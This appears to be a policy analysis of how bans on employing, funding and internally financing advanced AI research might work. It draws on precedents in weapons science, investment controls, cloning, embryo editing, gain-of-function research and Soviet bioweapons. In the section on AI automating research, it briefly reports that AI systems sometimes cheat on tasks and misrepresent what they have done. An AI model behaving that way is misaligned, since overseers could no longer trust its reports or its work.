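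When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, tens of thousands of weapons scientists lost much of their income. In 1992 Russian officials at a Moscow airport stopped a group of missile specialists who were on their way to North Korea. By 1996 staff at one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories were going months without pay.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Over two decades it gave tens of thousands of people more than $800 million in grants. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent for monitoring where former AI researchers work and for combining penalties with incentives.

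The feared exodus of Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states mostly didn't happen, though there were exceptions. International inspectors reported in 2011 that a foreign explosives expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Journalists identified him as a former Soviet weapons scientist, but he denied helping with nuclear weapons.

Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a 2005 paper and found that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less willing to. The grants may have made them less willing, or the scientists who applied for grants may have been less tempted to begin with.

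American auditors were more critical of a similar programme at the Department of Energy. In 2007 they reported that more than half of the scientists on the projects they examined had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some institutes had used the money to recruit younger scientists, which could have helped maintain the expertise that the programme was meant to disperse. Most recipients of Western grants also worked on the funded projects part-time and could continue weapons work for their own government.

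A programme for AI researchers would have some advantages. Most of them could earn a good living in ordinary software, finance or biology, so fewer would need support. Paying all 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies $300,000 a year each would cost $1.5 billion a year, which a large country could afford. The money might also buy goodwill from people who could report a secret project. But checking that the researchers had stopped would be harder than it was with weapons scientists, because someone on a government salary could still test a training method in the evening on a few rented chips.

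The choice of replacement work matters too. After the Second World War, the United States hired German rocket engineers under Project Overcast, later known as Operation Paperclip, which Scher and colleagues cite as an example of influencing researchers by paying them well. But the engineers went on to build rockets for the American army. If governments hired former AI researchers for national security work, they might only move the research from companies into the state.

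### How far would effort fall?

Scher speculates that criminalisation would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of today's level, assuming that individuals and companies mostly obey the law, that the work would become stigmatised, and that investors would withdraw. The exact range is not based on data. The Chinese chip companies' response supports the idea that lawful employers would comply quickly, but not any particular percentage.

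A given fall in effort could slow progress by very different amounts. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to *e^k*, where *e* is the remaining share of effort and *k* measures how much extra researchers help. A year's worth of today's progress then takes 1/*e^k* years. If *k* is 1, every researcher contributes equally. If *k* is ½, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much.

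| Remaining effort | Years needed if *k* = 1 | Years needed if *k* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |

At 5% of today's effort, a year's progress would take 20 years in the first case and about four and a half in the second. Either slowdown would make a large difference to hardware control. At the current pace, eight chips could match today's 10,000 after about six and a half years. With the ban, that would take about 130 years in the first case and 29 in the second.

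There are good reasons to expect *k* to be below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that additional researchers may duplicate work and struggle to divide the most valuable tasks between them. The researchers who remained would also have more chips each, unless hardware control took the chips away. Even so, Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think progress would probably slow dramatically if only a tenth of today's researchers remained.

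Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI follows the same pattern, a small workforce would fall further behind today's pace as the easier discoveries ran out, although they would run out more slowly with fewer researchers.

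Which researchers remain could matter more than how many. Five per cent of 5,000 people is 250, which is more than the number of people Luan would trust to develop a frontier model. Progress might fall much less than the table suggests if the best 250 stayed, but it might fall by more if they were the first to leave because they were well known and had other options. A state programme that paid well would try to keep the people a ban most needs to remove.

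### Can AI systems replace the missing staff?

The effect of a ban on employment depends on research needing people. In 2026 the leading laboratories reported that AI systems were doing a growing share of it. AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to figures that Chan and colleagues collected. They also report that in March AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development while people supervised it only in broad terms, and that by August it did 26%. OpenAI reported using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company. Google reported using it, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

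Outside tests show a similar trend. In one, an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the top of the scale fifteen months later.

The figures come from companies that benefit from looking advanced, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI was leading. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of research, because a person may still have chosen the experiment and checked the result. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

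The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the need for people to review all the code has become the main constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. If *s* is 26%, the limit is about 1.35 times. For the remaining 5% of researchers to match today's output, each would have to work 20 times as fast, so AI would need to do at least 95% of the job.

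That calculation treats shares of work as shares of time, and it leaves out the possibility that AI systems test many ideas people would never have tested. But it is a reason to think an employment ban would still have a large effect if it began now. The effect would shrink each year if the 26% figure kept rising. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A covert project of 100 people would be easier to staff than one of 10,000, and it would have fewer people who might report it.

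Full automation would remove the need for human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Experiments would still take computing power and time, which might slow progress. But Scher expects a project at this stage to need only computing power, and Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective.

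A legislature could delay this by extending the employment ban to AI labour, so that running AI agents on restricted research was the same offence as paying people to do it. This would work on companies if inspectors could check how they used AI. It would do little to stop a covert group that already had a capable model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 or more GPUs to train but only a few to run.

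Scher therefore also considers stopping developers from making models that can do AI research. An agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below some level on tests of AI research skills. These limits would make AI systems much worse at ordinary programming, which is one of their main commercial uses. They might also be unreliable, because researchers can't yet establish a model's full capabilities, and a model that did badly on the tests might do better with further training.

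## What would a ban on investment do?

The American superintelligence bill's ban on funding would probably hinder start-ups more than profitable companies, because start-ups usually need investors and profitable companies can often do without them.

### Where the money comes from

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect combined capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, including $220 billion by Amazon alone. Most of this pays for chips and data centres, and much of that equipment serves customers, so the total is a better guide to what these companies could afford than to what they spend on research.

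The four companies pay for this investment mainly with money from their other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in $498 billion in cash and they spent $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment, according to a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

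Some now need outside money too. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. SpaceX, which listed on the stock market in June, planned to invest $88.1 billion this year, partly in its Colossus data centres. Five large technology companies also borrowed by selling $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from the Italian regional news site LaC News24.

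Start-ups rely mostly on venture capital, in which investors buy shares in a young company, hoping to sell them later for much more. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, raised $1 billion this way in February 2024 and $700 million in January 2026. Universities depend on grants, fees and donations, and states use taxes. For example, the British government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips.

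Small experiments cost very little compared with what the four big companies spend. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the price of nine H100s, one more than its proposed limit, at $270,000 at least. The four companies together spend that much about every twelve seconds.

Renting is even cheaper. The table assumes an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a typical price in 2025, and runs at 40% of its top speed.

| Total work | Rental cost | Who could pay without investors |
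|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | $2,100 | A student with savings |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.1 million | A university department with a large grant |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $21 million | A wealthy individual or a medium-sized company |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $210 million | A large company, a state or a billionaire |

These are the costs of one successful run. A developer also pays for staff, failed runs and preliminary experiments, so a start-up competing at 10²⁶ FLOP needs several times the amount in the last row. It needs that much again for the next model. Very few founders have that much money, so a ban on investment could end frontier work by most start-ups that lack large revenues. It would barely affect a university laboratory that tests training methods, and it would leave Amazon and Google with most of their budgets.

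### How an investment ban works

The United States already restricts investment in Chinese AI under the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024; 31 CFR Part 850), which took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule could apply, for example, to an American venture fund that wants to put $50 million into a Shanghai start-up that trains language models.

The fund first has to work out whether the rule applies to it. The rule covers U.S. persons, as the 2022 rule on Chinese chip companies did, including anyone in the United States. The fund can't avoid the rule by investing through a Cayman Islands subsidiary, because it must take "all reasonable steps" to stop foreign companies it controls from making forbidden deals. One of its partners also can't approve the deal as a director of a Singapore fund, but may stay on that fund's board if they take no part in the decision.

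Next, the fund checks whether the deal counts as an investment. Buying shares counts, as do convertible loans, joint ventures and setting up a new business in China. An ordinary bank loan doesn't, unless it gives the lender a share of the profits, a right to appoint directors or something similar. The rule also exempts shares that trade on a stock exchange, and stakes of up to $2 million in an investment fund whose managers make the decisions.

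The rule prohibits the deal if the start-up develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. It also prohibits investment in AI for military use, intelligence or mass surveillance. For other models trained with more than 10²³ operations, the fund may invest but must notify the Treasury. It must also notify the Treasury of investments in smaller models intended for certain uses, such as breaking into computer systems to test their security.

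DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been in the middle group. An American fund could have bought shares in DeepSeek and reported the purchase afterwards, if no other prohibition applied.

The fund can't protect itself by avoiding awkward questions, because the Treasury can hold it responsible for facts it would have discovered by asking. It must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which can include asking the start-up about its models, seeking written guarantees and searching commercial databases. The fund should treat evasive answers from the start-up as a warning.

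For a permitted deal, the fund must file a report within 30 days of completion, giving the price, the reason for the investment, the start-up's owners and managers, and the known users of its technology. An executive certifies the report. The fund must also keep supporting documents for ten years, including the start-up's presentation to investors. This presentation would be useful evidence under an AI ban because founders often describe their aims more ambitiously to investors than on their websites.

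If the fund makes a prohibited investment, it faces a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the deal, here $100 million. The Treasury can also force it to sell. Someone who breaks the rule wilfully risks a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) notes that US officials don't review each deal in advance. Investors classify their own deals, which keeps the system cheap to run but makes it depend on their fear of a later investigation.

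A ban on funding domestic AI research could copy most of this procedure, but it would need a broader definition of funding. Part 850 doesn't cover gifts, ordinary loans or free computing time. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations, and either loans or free computing time could keep a small laboratory running.

### From thresholds to a flat ban

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law for seven years through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act added Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela to the countries covered. It also authorised $150 million a year for two years to run the programme, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025). The much older American programme that screens inbound foreign investment had about $45 million in 2025.

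In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury proposed new rules under the Act, with comments due by 7 December. The proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), would drop the computing thresholds and prohibit Americans from making covered investments in any Chinese developer of AI systems, whatever the system's size or purpose. The Treasury's reason, quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models".

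A company that builds a product on somebody else's model would usually count as a developer, and so would a holding company that gives an affiliate "high-level oversight". The proposal calls all the systems it covers "super intelligence" because an executive order from September requires that term. The term would include a delivery robot, and its meaning is very different from the one in the Sanders and Casar bill.

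The American government can accept such a broad definition because it wants to keep money out of a rival's whole AI industry. A legislature that wanted to stop only dangerous research at home could not use the same definition, because it would also cut off investment in translation software and medical imaging. The legislature would have to keep a threshold or list restricted topics, and the Treasury's experience suggests that a threshold soon becomes outdated.

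The proposal also drops the language on criminal penalties, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A maximum fine of twice the investment should still deter most professional investors, who have to answer to their own backers, but it might not deter a billionaire who cares more about building superintelligence than about money.

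### Did the American rule reduce Chinese funding?

Before the rule, Chinese AI companies received a good deal of American investment, which they stood to lose. American investors took part in 17% of investment deals in those companies between 2015 and 2021, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, 37% of all the money the companies raised, though some of it came from other investors.

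Tng and George, of the data company PitchBook, count $23.3 billion of venture investment in Chinese AI in 2021 and $7.8 billion in 2023. Investment recovered to $11 billion in 2024 and slipped to $10.5 billion in 2025, the first year of the rule. The two-thirds fall between 2021 and 2023 therefore came before the rule took effect, during a wider slump in Chinese venture capital. Some investors may have left early because they expected restrictions, but the timing makes it hard to attribute much of the fall to the rule.

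Deals involving foreign investors peaked at 9% to 10% of total deal value between 2018 and 2021 and later fell to 3.7%. Chinese government-linked investors made fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns* also links the loss of foreign capital to a growing reliance on government money. A ban that pushed private laboratories towards state funding would make their work harder to stop.

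The best-known Chinese developers still attracted investment. DeepSeek raised $700 million in August 2025, and Moonshot's valuation rose from $2.5 billion to $10 billion in two years.

The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the rule's first 21 months. That could be because investors stayed away, few deals met the criteria or some people didn't report. The behaviour of Chinese start-ups is better evidence that the rule had some effect. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes companies that closed their Chinese entities and moved their teams abroad to accept American capital.

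One of these companies, Manus, moved to Singapore, and the Treasury then struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment in it, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The proposed rules would cover a company that Chinese people control or that does its main business in China, wherever it is registered.

The effect of the new rules will also be hard to measure. China plans to require its own approval for American investment in its leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. Any further fall in investment could therefore be due to the new rules, China's requirement, or both.

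### What happened with cluster munitions

Several countries have banned investment in makers of cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Belgium was first, in March 2007. Its law stops banks from owning shares in the makers or lending to them, according to JURIST (2007). Parliament planned to publish a list of these companies. Two large Belgian banks, KBC and Fortis, had already ended such investments.

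The law defines financing as "all forms of financial support", namely credit, bank guarantees and buying a company's securities for the bank's own account (translated in IKV Pax Christi's *States banning investments in cluster munitions*, 2013). This covers ordinary loans, which the American rule mostly leaves out. But the law exempts funds that track a stock-market index. It also lets a bank finance a particular project if the company declares in writing that none of the money will go to the weapons.

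By 2013 twelve states had laws against some or all investment in makers of cluster munitions, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Updated List of specific national laws to implement the CCM* (2013). Campaigners began surveying banks, pension funds and other investors in 2009, and Arms Control Today's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009) reports that the first survey found a clear trend towards ending these investments. But the Cluster Munition Coalition (2011) still counted 166 institutions in 15 countries that invested in the makers.

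This count includes institutions in countries without a ban, so it doesn't test whether the Belgian law worked in Belgium, but it does show that a company that loses banks in some countries can still find others. PAX's *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions* (2018), a later edition of the survey, adds that such laws are "powerless without monitoring".

Customers may have mattered more than investors. The American manufacturer Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions, a few months after the US government held up deliveries of them to Saudi Arabia. It cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for sales abroad. Textron also makes aircraft, so it could drop the weapons without closing. A large technology company could also drop restricted research, but a laboratory with no other business would have to find another business or shut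 down.

### A venture-funded laboratory

An investment ban would work best on a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which had nothing to sell when it raised $1 billion. Its investors are professionals with lawyers, and the sums are too large to hide easily.

Even so, the laboratory could operate for years on money it already had. With $1 billion, it could buy 10,000 H100s for about $310 million and pay 100 people $1 million a year each for almost seven years, leaving aside electricity and other costs. It could also still receive money it had been promised, because Part 850 exempts payments under binding commitments made before the rule took effect. A ban on AI funding would have to cancel such commitments and forbid the laboratory to spend its existing money on the research.

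Foreign investors could also replace domestic ones. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) describes Kateeva, an American company that made printers for display screens. When American venture funds lost interest in its expensive expansion, Kateeva raised $88 million in 2016 from a group led by Chinese investors. The investors later gained more control, senior engineers left, and important technology appeared to move to China. If a country stopped its own investors from funding AI laboratories but let foreigners buy them, it could lose the researchers and their methods without stopping the work. The ban should therefore forbid laboratories from accepting investment from any country.

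Paine and colleagues also report that after the United States tightened its rules on foreign investment in start-ups in 2018, domestic capital became scarcer too, because the rules disrupted networks of investors. A ban on funding AI research would probably also deter some investors from backing permitted AI companies whose work is close to what is banned. That would help enforcement but make it harder to finance useful products.

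### An advertising company with an AI division

A ban on investment would not apply when a company gives its own AI researchers a budget, because nobody buys shares or makes a loan. Meta, for example, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and expects $135 billion to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026. One per cent of that would buy about 45,000 H100 chips.

A government could follow Belgium and forbid people to finance the whole company for as long as any part of it did restricted research. This threat is stronger than it was a few years ago because some of the big companies now spend more than they earn. Meta might well give up the research to keep its access to banks and bond markets, but it could instead delay some data centres and pay for the research from advertising revenue. The government would also have to decide whether to exempt shares that pension savers hold through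 index funds. Exempting them would weaken the threat, while forcing the funds to sell could cost millions of people money.

The more direct solution is to ban internal spending on restricted research, but the government would then need accounts that show this spending, and current accounts don't. Alphabet's annual report combines part of the cost of developing its general AI models with corporate expenses such as finance and legal staff, and it doesn't separate spending on a new training method from spending on a better spam filter.

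Under Part 850's accounting test, a holding company is covered if more than half of any one of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses comes through companies that do the restricted work. The test uses audited accounts where they exist. An advertising company could spend tens of billions of dollars on an AI subsidiary and stay below half on every measure.

A workable rule would require the company to keep a separate account for each AI research project above a certain size, listing its purpose, its staff and the chips it used. The account would have to price computing time at market rates. Otherwise a team that used 1,000 of the company's own H100s for a year might appear to cost only its salaries, even though renting the same chips would have cost about $26 million. The company would also have to disclose stakes in outside laboratories and any free computing it gave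 them, so that it couldn't move the work to a partner. A senior executive would certify the accounts, as Part 850 already requires for notifications.

Outside auditors would need a much lower threshold than usual. They normally look for errors large enough to matter to shareholders, and a common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with $100 billion in profit, that is $5 billion, enough to buy more than 18,000 clusters of nine H100s. A government could instead set the threshold in chip-hours, which a data centre's scheduling software already records. Auditors would then find a project using 1,000 chips, though probably not one researcher's four-day experiment on eight.

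### A state laboratory

A state laboratory has no investors for a ban to deter, and it is funded by the government that would enforce the ban. Part 850 expressly exempts official US government business.

A legislature can restrict publicly funded research through the budget. Since 2011, for example, Congress has forbidden NASA to use its funds for direct cooperation with the Chinese government without special permission. A similar clause could stop public laboratories and universities from spending government grants on restricted AI research. This would be one of the easiest parts of a ban to introduce, because universities already account for how they spend their grants and could lose future ones if they broke the rules.

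A ban on investment would work much less well against secret government programmes. The US government publishes the total budget of its national intelligence programme, $76.5 billion in 2024, but few details. Buying 10,000 H100s, which could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a month, would take 0.4% of that budget. A few members of Congress can see the classified budget, so an American agency would have to deceive them or win their support. In a country where no independent body checks the government's spending, the ban would not restrain a state laboratory at all.

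## Have research bans held where the equipment was ordinary?

Governments have tried to stop several kinds of biological research that need only ordinary laboratory equipment. A fertility clinic owns most of the equipment needed to clone a person, and a vaccine factory owns tanks that could grow anthrax. Inspectors can't find forbidden work by looking for machines, so these bans had to restrict people and institutions, as an organisational ban on AI would. Nuclear weapons are a worse comparison, despite the long history of nuclear secrecy, because a bomb also needs uranium or plutonium.

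The three standards of success apply here too: (a) lawful organisations stop doing the research openly, (b) progress slows substantially worldwide, and (c) nobody does the research.

### Cloning people

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned an adult sheep to produce Dolly. They had removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder, and placed the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. Fertility clinics already had the microscopes and fine needles needed for this, and staff who could use them.

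Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. In 2001 the British Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and France later set a maximum of 30 years. The US Congress never passed a ban. Most members opposed cloned babies, but they couldn't agree whether to forbid cloned embryos for medical research as well. American cloners would still have faced state laws, a drug regulator that claimed authority over their work, and a shortage of respectable funders.

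Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed to have produced one in December 2002 but never let independent scientists test the child. As far as anyone knows, the restrictions on reproductive cloning have met all three standards.

However, the ban on human cloning was never tested against people who badly wanted to break it, because cloning was difficult and had few customers. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they used 63 surrogate mothers to get two animals that survived. Anyone who tried this with people would need dozens of willing women and would have to expect miscarriages and sick babies. Infertile couples already had easier ways to have a child.

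### Gene-edited babies

Editing embryos' genes is a somewhat harder test, because it could eventually spare families a serious inherited disease. The child can pass the edits on. Since 2012 a cheap method called CRISPR has put such editing within reach of many biology laboratories.

A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that, of 96 countries with a relevant policy, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy and none expressly allowed it. The United States restricts its regulator instead of the scientists. Since December 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials of the procedure.

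Chinese ministry rules had forbidden implanting edited human embryos since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty. He Jiankui, an associate professor at a university in Shenzhen, broke them in 2018. His employer, his funders and an ethics committee could each have stopped him, but he got around all three. He took unpaid leave from the university, which later said it had known nothing. Provincial investigators found that he had raised the money himself. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), his team forged the ethics certificate. Hoping to produce babies immune to HIV, the team recruited eight couples in which the man had the virus and implanted edited embryos. Two women became pregnant and had three babies between them.

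He Jiankui was not very secretive. He hired a publicist and told several American scientists about the project. Some objected, but none raised a public alarm. In November 2018 he entered the trial in a public register, where a journalist from *MIT Technology Review* found it just before He was due to speak at a conference in Hong Kong. He then announced the births of twins in online videos. The court later decided that he and two colleagues had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", as Xinhua reports, and he could not have become famous for the work without making it public.

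The court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also confirmed the third birth, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*. The three men were charged with illegal medical practice because none of them was qualified to work as a doctor. Prosecutors might have had more trouble convicting a qualified doctor. China has since closed that gap by making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison.

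He Jiankui also faced professional sanctions. His university dismissed him, and a journal retracted his essay on the ethics of embryo editing. According to Times Higher Education, his main manuscript was still unpublished when *MIT Technology Review* released excerpts in December 2019. That year Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and there is no sign that he went ahead.

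The restrictions on embryo editing meet (a), since no lawful clinic offers it, and they probably meet (b). They have failed (c) at least once. They may have failed it more often, because a gene-edited child looks like any other, and a doctor who wanted money rather than recognition would have no reason to register a trial.

The commercial motive is growing. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. It says it won't try to produce a baby until editing has been shown to be safe.

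### The American pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it a new or stronger ability. In 2012, for example, two teams published experiments in which they altered a bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, but the altered virus might escape.

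After several accidents at federal laboratories, the American government paused new funding in October 2014 for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. According to the U.S. government (2014), the pause didn't cover computer models, work on isolated genes, or tests on natural viruses that were unlikely to strengthen them. Researchers on government contracts had to stop, but the government only asked those who already held grants to do so.

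Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that this was a pause on government funding, though people often describe it as a pause on the research. A company or foundation could still legally have paid for the same experiments.

The pause also had exceptions for work that the head of a funding agency considered "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. It affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exceptions, according to figures from Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. NIH, which funds most American medical research, kept accepting applications for such projects during the pause, according to its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The government had planned for the pause to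 last 12 months, but it lasted 38.

#### The Wuhan grant

One project that raised questions under the pause was carried out partly in China. NIH had given a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes what happened.

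In May 2016 NIH staff read in a progress report that EcoHealth planned to combine parts of different coronaviruses, and they asked whether the pause applied. EcoHealth replied that the new viruses were highly unlikely to cause disease. It promised to stop and inform NIH if any of them grew much faster than expected. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that an internal NIH committee also looked at the experiments. In July NIH decided that the pause didn't apply and made EcoHealth's promise a condition of the grant.

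NIH was then relying on EcoHealth to report on itself. A progress report due in September 2019 arrived almost two years late, and NIH didn't follow up until July 2021. NIH concluded from this report that one experiment had produced the kind of growth that EcoHealth should have reported immediately. EcoHealth disputes that the report was late and that the experiment produced such growth, and the auditors took no position on the science. EcoHealth failed to obtain the Wuhan laboratory's scientific records because the laboratory stopped cooperating after COVID-19 broke out.

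An AI ban that let researchers classify their own work would have the same weakness. Those who know most about an experiment are usually those who want to do it, and a funder has little power over a subcontractor in another country.

#### Prohibition since 2025

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review of individual projects. Applicants had to show that no safer method would answer their question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, objected in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* (2017) that only dangerous experiments can answer some questions, so the most dangerous work could pass this test.

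The review also depended on federal money. In 2022 scientists at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The combined virus was much deadlier to mice than Omicron, though less deadly than the early strain. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and so hadn't needed to tell NIH.

GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the White House ordered a new policy in May 2025 and that NIH suspended funding in June for projects that might be dangerous. The government released the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026. NIH calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It was due to take effect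 in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

The new policy covers any pathogen, while the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. It bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including attempts to revive extinct pathogens and to build "mirror life", microbes made from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also monitor some research that others pay for, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. This extends the policy to some private projects, but the same approach wouldn't work on an AI company that takes no grants. Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) explains that full control of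 privately funded research would need a new law.

Scientists complain that the definitions are vague. Of 40 projects suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Lipsitch told the reporters that the policy could in practice be too loose or too strict. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria, so that reviewers would reach the same answer about the same experiment. An AI ban defined by research topic would need similar criteria.

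It is also hard to say what society loses when the research stops. GAO asked eight experts whether gain-of-function research had helped to produce vaccines or treatments, and they were evenly split.

The 2014 pause only partly met (a), because it had exceptions and didn't bind private laboratories. There is no good evidence on (b), because nobody measured how much research on these viruses slowed worldwide. The government didn't attempt (c).

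### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It doesn't forbid research as such, and it has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union was building the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents.

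Much of this programme belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty. It looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and partly was one, since it made vaccines and other medicines. The army paid for the secret part, in which scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus. Ken Alibek, once its deputy director, put its staff at about 30,000 across dozens of sites. Many junior employees knew only their own task or believed that the work was defensive.

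The Soviet Union had two reasons to cheat. Its leaders wanted the weapons, and some of them assumed the Americans, who had renounced theirs in 1969, were secretly cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could reassure the other.

The first strong hint of the Soviet weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Satellite photographs of several of the programme's sites had not settled the question, because a building that makes weapons can look like one that makes vaccines from above.

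In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected during a trip to Paris and told British intelligence what the organisation did. British and American officials then pressed for access and visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts obstructed them and denied everything. In 1992 Alibek left for the United States, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme existed and ordered it to end. By then it had run for 17 years under the treaty, 14 of them before Pasechnik defected. The US government still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

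The treaty achieved (a), because no state now admits to making biological weapons and no company advertises for staff to develop them. It clearly failed to achieve (c), and its record on (b) is mixed. Several countries stayed out of the field, but the Soviet programme grew after the treaty began, and its scientists could read the latest Western work on genetics in ordinary journals.

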